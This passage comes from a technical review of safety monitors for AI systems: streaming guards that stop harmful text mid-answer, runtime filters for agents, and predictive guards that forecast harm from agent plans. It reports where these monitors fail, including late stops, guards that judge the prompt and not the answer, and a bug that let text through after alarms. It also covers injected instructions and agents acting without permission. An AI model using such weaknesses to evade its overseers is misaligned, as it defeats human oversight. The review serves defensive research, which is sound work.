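The same filter then supervised the scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5 language models, some of whose runs included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, harm occurred in between 0% and 84.7% of runs, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. The results for three of the language models show how differently the filter affected their work:

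| Model | Harm without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle model kept changing permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and queried the model again, the model often went back for the confirmation and finished the task. The smallest model never recovered from its mistake and always halted.

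These results are impressive for a filter that had never seen an attack, but the sandbox was very simple. A real shell is a single tool that accepts endless possible commands. Engineers would have to sort these into classes and list every result that matters, and one missing result breaks the guarantee. The chosen facts also have to capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this on the logs, and the test detected the problem when they removed the fact about confirmation, but it can't prove that nothing else is missing. The method also assumes that halting is always safe, which isn't true of an agent halfway through an update.

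### Barriers for generated text

Control barrier functions can also steer text generation. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains safety classifiers on a language model's internal activations and adjusts those activations when they approach the region classified as unsafe. Adversarial prompts succeeded much less often as a result. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) require text to stay a minimum distance below the toxicity limit, since text just below it leaves no room for error. So far they have tested this only in simulations on a small transformer.

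In both cases, the guarantee concerns the classifier's score. If the classifier scores harmful text as safe, the barrier condition will still be met. Filtering text is also easier than filtering the car's actions, because text does nothing until someone reads it or a program runs it.

### What a software agent can fall back on

For a software agent, the closest equivalent to braking is to pause and restore an earlier copy of its files, which has the same limits as in tree search. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems and finds that all of them need a separate check of what has already reached outside services. Without a record of those effects, a restored agent may repeat them.

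One of the reviewed systems, ACRFence, logs irreversible effects and checks the log after a restore, but someone must first identify those effects as irreversible. Another, Planarian, runs compensating actions, such as a refund for a payment, which helps only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare in advance how reversible each call is. It proposes treating calls that disclose information separately, since restoring a file doesn't make anyone forget what was in it. A filter could use these declarations to decide whether safe recovery would still be possible.

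In the disk cleanup episode, a tested snapshot of the folder would have made the deletion recoverable. A filter that protects only the data would then have let the agent go ahead, even though the user had asked only for a recommendation. To prevent that, the definition of failure has to include acting without permission as well as losing files.

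## Stopping harmful text while it is being written

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the user each word as the model writes it. If a program checks only the finished answer, it catches harmful text too late, and holding back the whole answer until the check is done makes the user wait. A *streaming guard* is a monitor that scores an answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

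A guard that checks finished answers can flag a harmless one or pass a harmful one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two more errors that only a streaming guard can make. It can stop a prefix that would have stayed harmless, or stop an answer after the user has seen the harm. Waiting for stronger evidence tends to reduce the first error but increase the second, because more harmful text gets through before the guard acts.

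Running an ordinary guard on every fragment works badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify complete answers. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it saw them whole, but 37% when it checked them as they grew. Like ARGS, this approach treats each fragment as a finished text, and the model had seen no fragments in training. The number of checks matters too. If each of 200 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would stop 18% of harmless answers. (Errors on neighboring prefixes tend to coincide, so the real effect is smaller.)

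Li and colleagues trained their own guard on labels for individual words. A language model labeled each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counted as a harmful word. The guard stops an answer once it has found a set number of harmful tokens. At the same size, it flagged only 2% of harmless answers and caught 97% of harmful ones, after seeing 18% of the answer on average. The 18% figure doesn't show that the guard stopped answers in time, because the harm may have begun in the first sentence.

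### Three targets for the same sentence

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the answer begins "The first step in building a bomb is to". What score should a guard learn to give this prefix? Current systems use three different targets:

- **Boundary detection:** has the text already crossed the line? Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, learns to find the earliest token at which an answer becomes unsafe.
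- **Copied label:** will this finished answer be labeled harmful? Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's streaming guard to predict the complete answer's label from every prefix.
- **Forecast:** how harmful are the likely continuations on average? This is the target of StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, introduced in April 2026.

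Say that the answer in the training data goes on to give usable instructions. Say also that 4 of 16 sampled continuations are harmful after the word "The", and 14 of 16 after the longer prefix. The targets are then:

| Text so far | Boundary detection | Copied label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "The first step in building a bomb is to" | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The same, followed by usable instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

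If the answer had instead continued with a refusal, the copied label would be 0 for the first two prefixes, and the other two targets would stay the same.

Boundary detection resembles the "violated" verdict in runtime verification. Once the instructions are on the screen, no continuation can remove them, so even the best ending is harmful. A perfect boundary detector would never stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, but it couldn't act before the harm began. A forecast can act earlier, but it will also stop some answers that would have stayed harmless. If the scores were exact for the model being guarded, a threshold of 0.5 would limit these needless stops to at most half of all stops.

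According to Lenin and colleagues, the labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream also come from rollouts. The Qwen team samples continuations from every prefix and looks for the earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe. A language model then has to confirm that choice. So both guards learn from an own-continuation score, but Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces it to a yes or no.

Kavumba and colleagues also argue that boundary labels depend on how one model splits text into tokens, while a forecast applies to the text itself and works for any model. This advantage seems minor, because Lenin and colleagues store the start of the harm as a position in the text and convert it to tokens afterward.

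### Why copied labels make "The" look dangerous

Sharma and colleagues penalize the guard at every prefix $h_k$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\left(y,\,p(h_k)\right)$$

where $p(h_k)$ is the guard's predicted probability of harm. The cross-entropy BCE is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. A low score for "The" therefore increases the loss whenever the answer turns out to be harmful, even though the word itself is innocent.

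*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers that share a harmless beginning, only one of which later becomes harmful. The loss for the shared beginning is lowest at a score of 0.5, which is a correct forecast for a training set in which half of such answers become harmful. But if only one in a thousand does in real use, the score is 500 times too high.

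A copied label is in effect a rollout label based on a single rollout, written by whichever model or person produced the training answer. Averaging over many answers removes the noise, but the result still depends on how often the training answers were harmful. If each prompt appears with only one answer, the training data also has no examples of the same prompt and opening leading to different endings.

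Sharma and colleagues partly address this with a *cumulative maximum*. During training, they gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score so far. A high score on "The" in a harmless answer then adds to the loss at that token and every later one. This matches how people use the guard, because a stop can't be undone.

### How StreamGuard gets its forecasts

StreamGuard replaces the single copied label with an own-continuation score. A mixture of language models writes the endings, and a judge scores the harm in each completed answer from 0 to 1. (Kavumba and colleagues call the average $V^*$, another star that doesn't mean an optimal value.) The procedure is the one for labeling reasoning steps, with a safety judge in place of the known answer:

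1. Take answers to unsafe prompts from four public safety datasets and cut them at many points.
2. Have four models continue each prefix four times: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.
3. Have Qwen3Guard-8B-strict, a guard for finished text, score all 16 completed answers.
4. Use the average score as the target for that prefix. For the complete answer, use the dataset's own label.
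5. Train StreamGuard to predict these targets from the prompt and the prefix.

In use, StreamGuard stops an answer when two tokens in a row score above 0.5. Safe prompts need no rollouts, because in these datasets unsafe answers follow only unsafe prompts.

Sampling takes the most compute, since labeling every token of a 200-token answer would require 3,200 rollouts. Labeling only about every eighth token worked just as well and would require about 400. The 8-billion-parameter version of the finished guard takes 9.5 milliseconds per token, slightly less than a Llama model of the same size takes to generate one.

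### Measuring whether a stop came in time

Kavumba and colleagues tested timing on 813 harmful answers from QwenGuardTest, a benchmark that marks the sentence where the harm begins. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

| Guard, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

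StreamGuard stopped about 22 more answers on time. This modest improvement may not come from the forecasting target, because the two guards also differ in their base models and training data, and the paper includes no comparison with the same model trained on boundary labels.

The benchmark has two other weaknesses. Every answer in it is harmful, so a guard that stopped every answer at the first word would always be on time. Kavumba and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately, on harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful requests. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard didn't get its better timing by flagging more answers overall. The second weakness is that the harm begins in the first sentence of 91% of the benchmark's answers, so the results give little evidence about answers that turn harmful only after several paragraphs.

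Sharma and colleagues tested whether their system stopped harmful answers too late by checking the text a user would have seen. They took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output guard had stopped an answer, they cut it at that point and had a language model compare the visible part with the answer of a model without safeguards. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the visible part was already harmful.

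This measure is more relevant than the position of a sentence, because a few words of a harmful sentence may be useless to the reader. But the 1.17% is a share of all attempts, including those that a separate guard blocked before the model wrote anything, so the share of late stops must be higher among answers that the output guard stopped midway.

An alarm raised in time must also stop the text immediately. During Anthropic's red teaming, in which outsiders tried to get past the guards, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after an alarm. One reported attack seemed to have defeated the system completely until the team found the error.

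### Changing the assumed continuation

Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions of StreamGuard on different summaries of the rollout scores. A high score means harm here, so the highest score among a prefix's rollouts is a worst-case target and the lowest is a best-case target. In other versions, they kept the average but had a single model write all the continuations. In the table, false alarms are measured on the harmless answers just described, and F1 is averaged over six benchmarks of complete answers.

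| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (worst case) | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average (standard) | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 81.2 |
| Lowest score (best case) | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |
| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |

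As expected, a guard trained on the worst continuation stops answers earlier but raises more false alarms, while one trained on the best continuation tends to stop an answer only once harm is nearly certain. Training on the best continuation more than triples the share of late stops and lowers the false alarm rate only from 4.5% to 4.1%, a difference of one or two answers on this test.

The trained guards differ less than their targets alone would suggest. If 10% of a prefix's continuations are harmful, the average target is about 0.1, but the highest of 16 scores has an 81% chance of coming from a harmful continuation. The guards probably differ less because most prefixes don't have such a mix of continuations. The first few words of an answer may already determine whether most continuations help or refuse.

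The choice of model to write the continuations matters almost as much as the method of combining their scores. Replacing Llama 3 8B with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the on-time rate by 8 points, while replacing the average with the best case lowered it by 10. Kavumba and colleagues warn that a model that refuses too readily will make dangerous prefixes look safe, which might explain the Qwen result. Rollout labels for reasoning steps depend in the same way on the model that completes them.

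None of this shows which continuations are right for a particular chatbot. If the chatbot usually refuses dangerous requests, its own rollouts will make almost all of its prefixes look safe, but a guard is needed mainly when the usual refusal has failed. A mixture of models is a reasonable compromise. Four models with 16 rollouts in total also did slightly better than two models with 32, so variety may matter more than the number of rollouts.

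### A loss that ignores harmless openings

Cunningham and colleagues solve the problem of copied labels without rollouts. Their guard includes a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. They still have only one label per conversation but change how much each token counts in training.

The probe gives each token a score in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. They average the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't cause an alarm, and call the result $\bar z_t$. The loss is then

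$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\left(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\right),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and tokens with high scores get most of the weight. The parameter $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly. As it approaches zero, only the highest score in the text counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally.

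Consider an answer with three positions that score −4, −4 and 3, which correspond to harm probabilities of 2%, 2% and 95%. The loss depends on the label and the weighting:

| Weighting | If the answer is harmful | If the answer is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.69 | 1.03 |
| Weights from the formula | 0.06 | 3.04 |

If the answer is harmful, these scores are good, because the opening is harmless and the probe raises the alarm at the end. Equal weights still give a large loss for the two low scores, but the new weights almost eliminate it. If the answer is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the new weights roughly triple its loss. This is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the whole answer. Low scores throughout a harmful answer still give a large loss, since three scores of −4 would have equal weights and a loss of 4.02.

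The formula resembles the soft value, but takes a soft maximum over positions in one text instead of over possible continuations. The probe must give a high score somewhere in each harmful text and nowhere in a harmless one, so it no longer has to predict the ending from the first word. This is close to boundary detection without boundary labels. However, the loss barely penalizes a late alarm.

In tests on about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the guard raised an alarm at any point in the answer, so the tests don't show whether the new loss delays alarms. The paper also doesn't repeat the 2025 measurement of late stops.

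The full system has two stages: the probe checks all traffic, and a larger classifier also checks anything the probe scores highly, which was about 5.5% of traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Sharma and colleagues had reported a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals for the earlier system.

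### Guards that judge the prompt and ignore the answer

A guard can also do well on ordinary benchmarks by predicting the ending from the user's request alone. Lenin and colleagues found this in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, an open streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters that they released in 2026. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in its initial training data, 98% were harmful from the first token, so training did little to teach the guard how an answer changes from harmless to harmful.

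The test for this used 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard handles a pair correctly if it stops only the harmful answer. The first version did so for 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the safe one. If it had been responding to the content of the answers but making mistakes, it should sometimes have stopped only the safe one. Its alarms on harmful answers also typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

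Such an early alarm would be a success for a forecasting guard if the prefix made harm likely, but here it seems to reflect only how the training models usually answered that kind of request. A guard's first estimate should draw on how such requests are usually answered, but that estimate has to change as the answer develops. StreamGuard's rollouts may help, since they show several endings for the same prompt. Kavumba and colleagues didn't test matched pairs, though, and a benchmark where harm nearly always begins in the first sentence can't reveal the problem.

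Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 training answers in matched safe and harmful versions. About half of the harmful ones start with safe text. A generator writes the safe and harmful parts separately, so the researchers know exactly where the harm begins. They label tokens before that point safe and later ones unsafe, and tokens within 16 positions of it count three times as much in the loss.

Two failed attempts show why the matching matters. In one, the researchers relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. False alarms fell by half, but the share of harm the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points. In the other, the two answers in each pair came from different generators. The share of pairs the guard handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect that the guard had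 partly learned to recognize the generators' writing styles.

The released guard averages the weights of the first version and a version trained further on the new data. Its F1 on the six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, with 38% fewer false alarms. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team used the first version's errors on the same benchmarks to decide which new training answers to generate. They excluded the benchmark answers themselves and screened for near-copies.

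Averaging the weights also made the guard worse at detecting harm that begins midway. In an earlier round of development, the averaged guard detected 47.6% of such cases, while the version trained further on matched answers detected 72.6%. The averaged guard scored higher on the benchmark, 81.0 against 76.3. Choosing a guard by its score on complete answers can therefore mean choosing one that misses more of the harm that begins midway, which is what makes streaming difficult.

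For the most dangerous topics, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before showing it. If a guard usually needs 16 tokens of harmful text to detect it confidently, a 16-token buffer would keep those tokens off the screen, and the guard could rely less on predicting how the answer will end. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that takes 99 milliseconds per token, as in Kavumba and colleagues' measurements, the user would wait about 1.6 seconds longer for the first word.

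## Forecasting harm while an agent is working

A guard for an agent can check each action before the agent carries it out. This works well if the dangerous action looks dangerous. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step is routine office work, so a guard that looks only at the current action would probably approve all three, even though together they publish a confidential document.

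A guard that keeps a record of the earlier steps could catch this without predicting anything. The record would show that the folder now holds a confidential file, so the guard could block the link at the last moment. A guard that forecasts could step in sooner, when the agent moves the file, because the move makes a leak more likely. Most predictive guards also use the history of the run, so when one does well, it can be hard to tell whether the forecast or the history is responsible.

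Forecasts are essential when an action causes damage later without any further mistake by the agent, because blocking a later action would not prevent the damage. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but package managers and other services that need the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

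### Estimating the chance of staying safe

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, make forecasts by counting what happened in earlier runs:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The answers at any moment form a *symbolic state*.
2. The agent performs the task repeatedly without a monitor, and a program converts each run into a sequence of symbolic states.
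3. The program counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
4. During a new run, the monitor looks up the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from where it is now.
5. If that chance is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either halts the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

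The chance of staying safe is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 once the task has ended safely. For every other state $s$, it is the average over the states that could come next:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')$$

This is an own-continuation score. The policy is the agent as it behaved in the recorded runs, and the outcome is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one.

To use made-up numbers for the shared-file example, suppose that after finding a confidential file, the agent finishes without moving it 70% of the time and moves it into the workspace folder 30% of the time. Once the file is there, the agent finishes without sharing it 60% of the time and creates a public link 40% of the time. The chance of staying safe is then 0.6 after the move and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 before it. A monitor that intervenes when this chance falls below 0.7 would wait until the file reaches the folder. With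 a threshold of 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the agent finds the file, although 88% of those runs would have ended safely.

Wang and Wei's underlying safety rule requires that no possible path lead to an unsafe state. Taken literally, this is a worst-case test, and the agent fails it both before and after moving the file, because a path to the public link exists in both cases, even if only one run in a million would lead to the link. If the rule instead used the probability of staying safe, the monitor could distinguish an unlikely danger from a likely one, but the result would depend on how this particular agent tends to behave.

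The estimate also depends on how the program treats events it has never observed. For the household agents, it adds one imaginary observation for each next state that the expert's rules permit. If the agent visited a state 30 times, three next states are possible, and the unsafe one never occurred, the program estimates the probability of the unsafe state as 1/33, or 3%. That is reasonable for an agent that behaves as it did in the logs, but far too low if the agent has just read a malicious instruction in a file to do the unsafe thing. The certificate of Baheri and Wei, described earlier, instead treats such gaps in the logs as maximally uncertain.

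As with Baheri and Wei's certificate, the chosen facts must capture everything relevant about the past. A file that the user asked the agent to share and a file that the agent moved by mistake look identical unless one of the facts records the user's permission. Wang and Wei derive how many runs guarantee an accurate estimate, but the guarantee doesn't cover this kind of omission. Their experiments used only 30 runs per task, while the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 to meet the guarantee.

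### What the interventions cost

The main test used GPT-4o-mini as a household agent in a simulator. Wang and Wei compared stopping the run to *reprompting*, in which the agent receives a warning and decides again.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
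| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reprompt below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Reprompting reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the unmonitored agent's completion rate. The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behavior by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

In those results, halting below 0.9 appears only slightly better than halting runs at random. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so apparently every run either broke a safety rule or completed the task. If so, halting below 0.9 stopped 94% of the runs that would have broken a rule and 82% of those that would have succeeded, whereas random halting would stop equal shares of both. The monitor probably halted so many successful runs because the agent was unsafe in 41% of runs without it. On a typical task, the agent's chance of staying safe would have been around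 0.6 before it did anything, far below the threshold.

Reprompting does better because a false alarm costs less. An agent that was going to finish safely can read the warning and carry on.

Wang and Wei also tested the method on a driving simulator, where they measured how many seconds the alarm came before a collision or traffic violation. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning and raised no false alarms on the safe drives. But in three of the seven scenarios, the warning time was under a second. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

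### Labels that fade with distance from the harm

ProbGuard needs an expert to choose the facts for each kind of task, whereas DreamGuard learns its own summary of the run. A frozen language model converts the instruction, the observations and the proposed action into lists of numbers, and a small recurrent network updates a fixed-size state at each step. The network then predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, and gives one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, because no language model has to write out its reasoning.

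To train the second score, Lin and colleagues find the first hazardous action in each recorded run and label the steps before it. A step that comes $d$ steps before the hazard gets the label

$$y = e^{-(d-1)/1.5} \quad \text{for } d = 1, 2, 3$$

and earlier steps get 0. The labels are therefore 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the one before that, and 0.26 for the third. When the agent finds the file, moves it and shares it, the move gets a label of 1 and finding the file gets 0.51. In a run where the agent does the same first two things but never shares the file, both labels are 0.

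A network trained on many such runs learns to predict the average label. In the earlier made-up example, a public link follows the move in 40% of runs, so the score for moving the file should be about 0.4. Finding the file leads to a link two steps later in 12% of runs, so its score should be about 0.12 × 0.51, or 0.06. The score is another own-continuation forecast, but it gives less weight to later harm and ignores anything more than three steps away.

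On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk accumulates over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. The test was probably small, since these percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones. Because the average lead is longer than the three steps the labels cover, some alarms must have come at steps where the correct label was 0. Perhaps the network had learned which kinds of task tend to go wrong. Lin and colleagues trained and tested it on different runs from the same benchmark, which would make those kinds of task easier to learn.

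On ASSE-Security, which contains mostly immediate dangers such as injected instructions, DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. This figure understates how often it prevented harm, because it excludes runs in which DreamGuard blocked the hazardous action itself. DreamGuard raised an alarm at some point in 77.2% of unsafe runs, but some of those alarms may have come too late. The share of runs in which it prevented the harm is between the two figures.

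Raising the alarm all the time is also an easy way to intervene early. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict what happens next, early interventions on ASSE-Security rose to 63.0%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 92.0%.

DreamGuard also supervised a live GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The agent stayed safe in 72.9% of the unsafe cases, compared with 18.8% without a guard, and its success rate on the harmless cases fell only from 94.2% to 90.4%. With TS-Guard, which checks the current action without a forecast, the agent had the same success rate on the harmless cases and stayed safe in 66.7% of the unsafe ones, three fewer cases than with DreamGuard.

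### Forecasts written in words

SafePred uses a language model to predict how an agent's proposed action would change the screen and, separately, how it would affect the task in the longer term, such as whether it would create an obstacle that nobody can remove. The model then checks both predictions against a list of safety policies. If every proposed action looks too risky, the agent receives an explanation and makes a new plan.

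Chen and colleagues don't simulate the later steps one by one, because they consider such simulations unreliable when websites change or attackers interfere. This saves computation but leaves it unclear how the agent is assumed to continue. A statement that an action "may cause problems later" could describe what the agent will probably do or the worst that might happen, and these need different thresholds.

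The SafePred paper reports safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. One of these, WASP, tests injected instructions, which the paper classifies as short-term risks, so that result provides little evidence of long-term foresight. In a live test by Lin and colleagues, an agent guarded by SafePred stayed safe in 41.7% of the unsafe cases and succeeded in 67.3% of the harmless ones. Each check took 7 to 19 seconds in the same group's offline tests.

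*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a short summary of where a run is heading, then use that summary and the steps so far to judge whether the run is safe. The training data consists of about 75,000 prefixes from simulated runs. Training rewards the model for correct judgments. It also rewards each summary, half for resembling what happened next in the recorded run and half for leading to correct judgments.

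Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time with the resulting guard, an average of 23.0% with six other defenses, and 39.7% with no defense. On AgentDojo, the agent completed as many harmless tasks with the guard as without it. For the other three benchmarks, the paper gives only attack success rates, which a guard could reduce to zero by blocking everything.

Xiong and colleagues also tested several variations, which help to separate the value of the forecast from the rest of the training:

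| Version of the guard | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks, AgentDojo | Attacks, AgentLAB | Attacks, LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.0% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained without forecasts | 52.6% | 9.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Given a summary of the real continuation | 68.0% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Summaries rewarded only for resembling the record | 35.1% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 19.5% |

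The forecasts clearly helped. Replacing them with a summary of the real future lowered attack success by only another 1 to 3 points, so better forecasts wouldn't improve this guard much. Most of its remaining errors seem to come from the judgment. The most surprising result is in the last row, where training the model only to match what happened next made the guard much worse, both at stopping attacks and at letting harmless work continue.

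This may be because a summary describes only one future. If a step leads to disaster in 10% of runs, a summary will resemble the record most often if it leaves the disaster out. A numerical forecast can express the 10% chance, and the reward for correct judgments favors mentioning that chance in words.

### Recognizing a bad plan from its opening

*PreAct-Bench*, released in June 2026, tests whether models can tell where a run is heading before anything openly wrong has happened. It contains 1,000 written plans in five areas, including academia, cybersecurity and politics. The plans come in pairs that show an ethical and an unethical way of doing the same task. In one unethical plan, a professor introduces a grading rubric, trains the teaching assistants to use it, and sets up a final review that only senior staff control. The professor then uses the review to raise the grades of favored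 students. The model being tested sees only the steps before the grade changes.

The benchmark scores monitors by F1, which combines the share of bad plans a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 |
| Flag every plan | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without reasoning | 0.667 |
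| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.588 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175–0.261 |

Half of the plans are unethical, so a monitor that flags every plan catches all the unethical ones and is right half the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five areas, which suggests that it flagged every plan. Gemma3-4B has the same average F1, and its error rates show that it flagged nearly every plan in four of the areas.

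The guard models are far below that line because they rarely raise an alarm. They learned to recognize harmful content, and these openings contain none. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found a related weakness in complete agent runs. When two runs differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, guard models' verdicts were no better than guessing, but a simple classifier reading the same models' internal activations could rank up to 94% of the pairs correctly. So guards may contain useful information about an agent's actions that their verdicts don't reflect, although this experiment didn't involve forecasts.

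Reasoning lowered the average F1 score of all four Qwen3 models that the benchmark tested with and without it. The reasoning models often judged each step separately or trusted a plan because it followed a formal procedure. However, a lower F1 doesn't always mean a worse monitor. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model missed more bad plans in every area, but a larger share of its alarms were right. By contrast, the 30-billion-parameter model missed 52% of bad plans with reasoning and 27% without, while its alarms were about as reliable either way.

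The equal split also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. *PreAct-Bench* recalculates the results for a setting where 8% of plans are bad, a figure based on the share of malicious requests to chatbots. Gemma3-27B misses 14% of bad plans and, by the same calculation, flags about 14% of good ones. Of 1,000 plans, 80 of them bad, it would catch 69 of the bad ones and raise about 129 false alarms, so only 35% of its alarms would be right. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test but missed 31% of bad plans.

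The human score also needs some caution, because it comes from 40 plans per area and the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. People scored lower on complete plans, where the misconduct is visible (between 0.76 and 0.86), than on the openings, which makes little sense if the two measures are comparable.

The monitors may be picking up on revealing wording. If the openings of good and bad plans were indistinguishable, nobody could reliably beat 0.667. The researchers removed many suspicious phrases, but the published grading example still includes asking the assistants for suggestions "to increase apparent transparency". Anyone who notices that phrase is detecting bad intent in the wording. Real agents may not describe their actions so revealingly, and a log of commands would contain no such phrases.

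### Do the predictions make agents safer?

A guard can raise safety scores without making good predictions, for example by blocking so much that the agent has little chance to do harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined this in November 2026. They ran four agent models in three settings:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts without outside forecasts.
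- **Optional prediction:** the agent can ask a second model to forecast the consequences of an action, then do as it likes.
- **Enforced prediction:** the second model checks actions before they happen. If it predicts too much risk, the action is blocked and the agent has to propose another.

The second model was normally a copy of the agent's own model, and its prompt followed SafePred's design. The next table gives the results on digital office tasks. Each cell shows a safety score, which falls when the agent crosses limits on tools, resources or information, followed by a task completion score. Both run from 0 to 100.

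| Agent model | No prediction | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Enforced predictions improved safety by 3 to 10 points for all four models tested, but two of them had noticeably lower completion. Optional predictions had no consistent effect. Agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of runs and then changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20% of the time.

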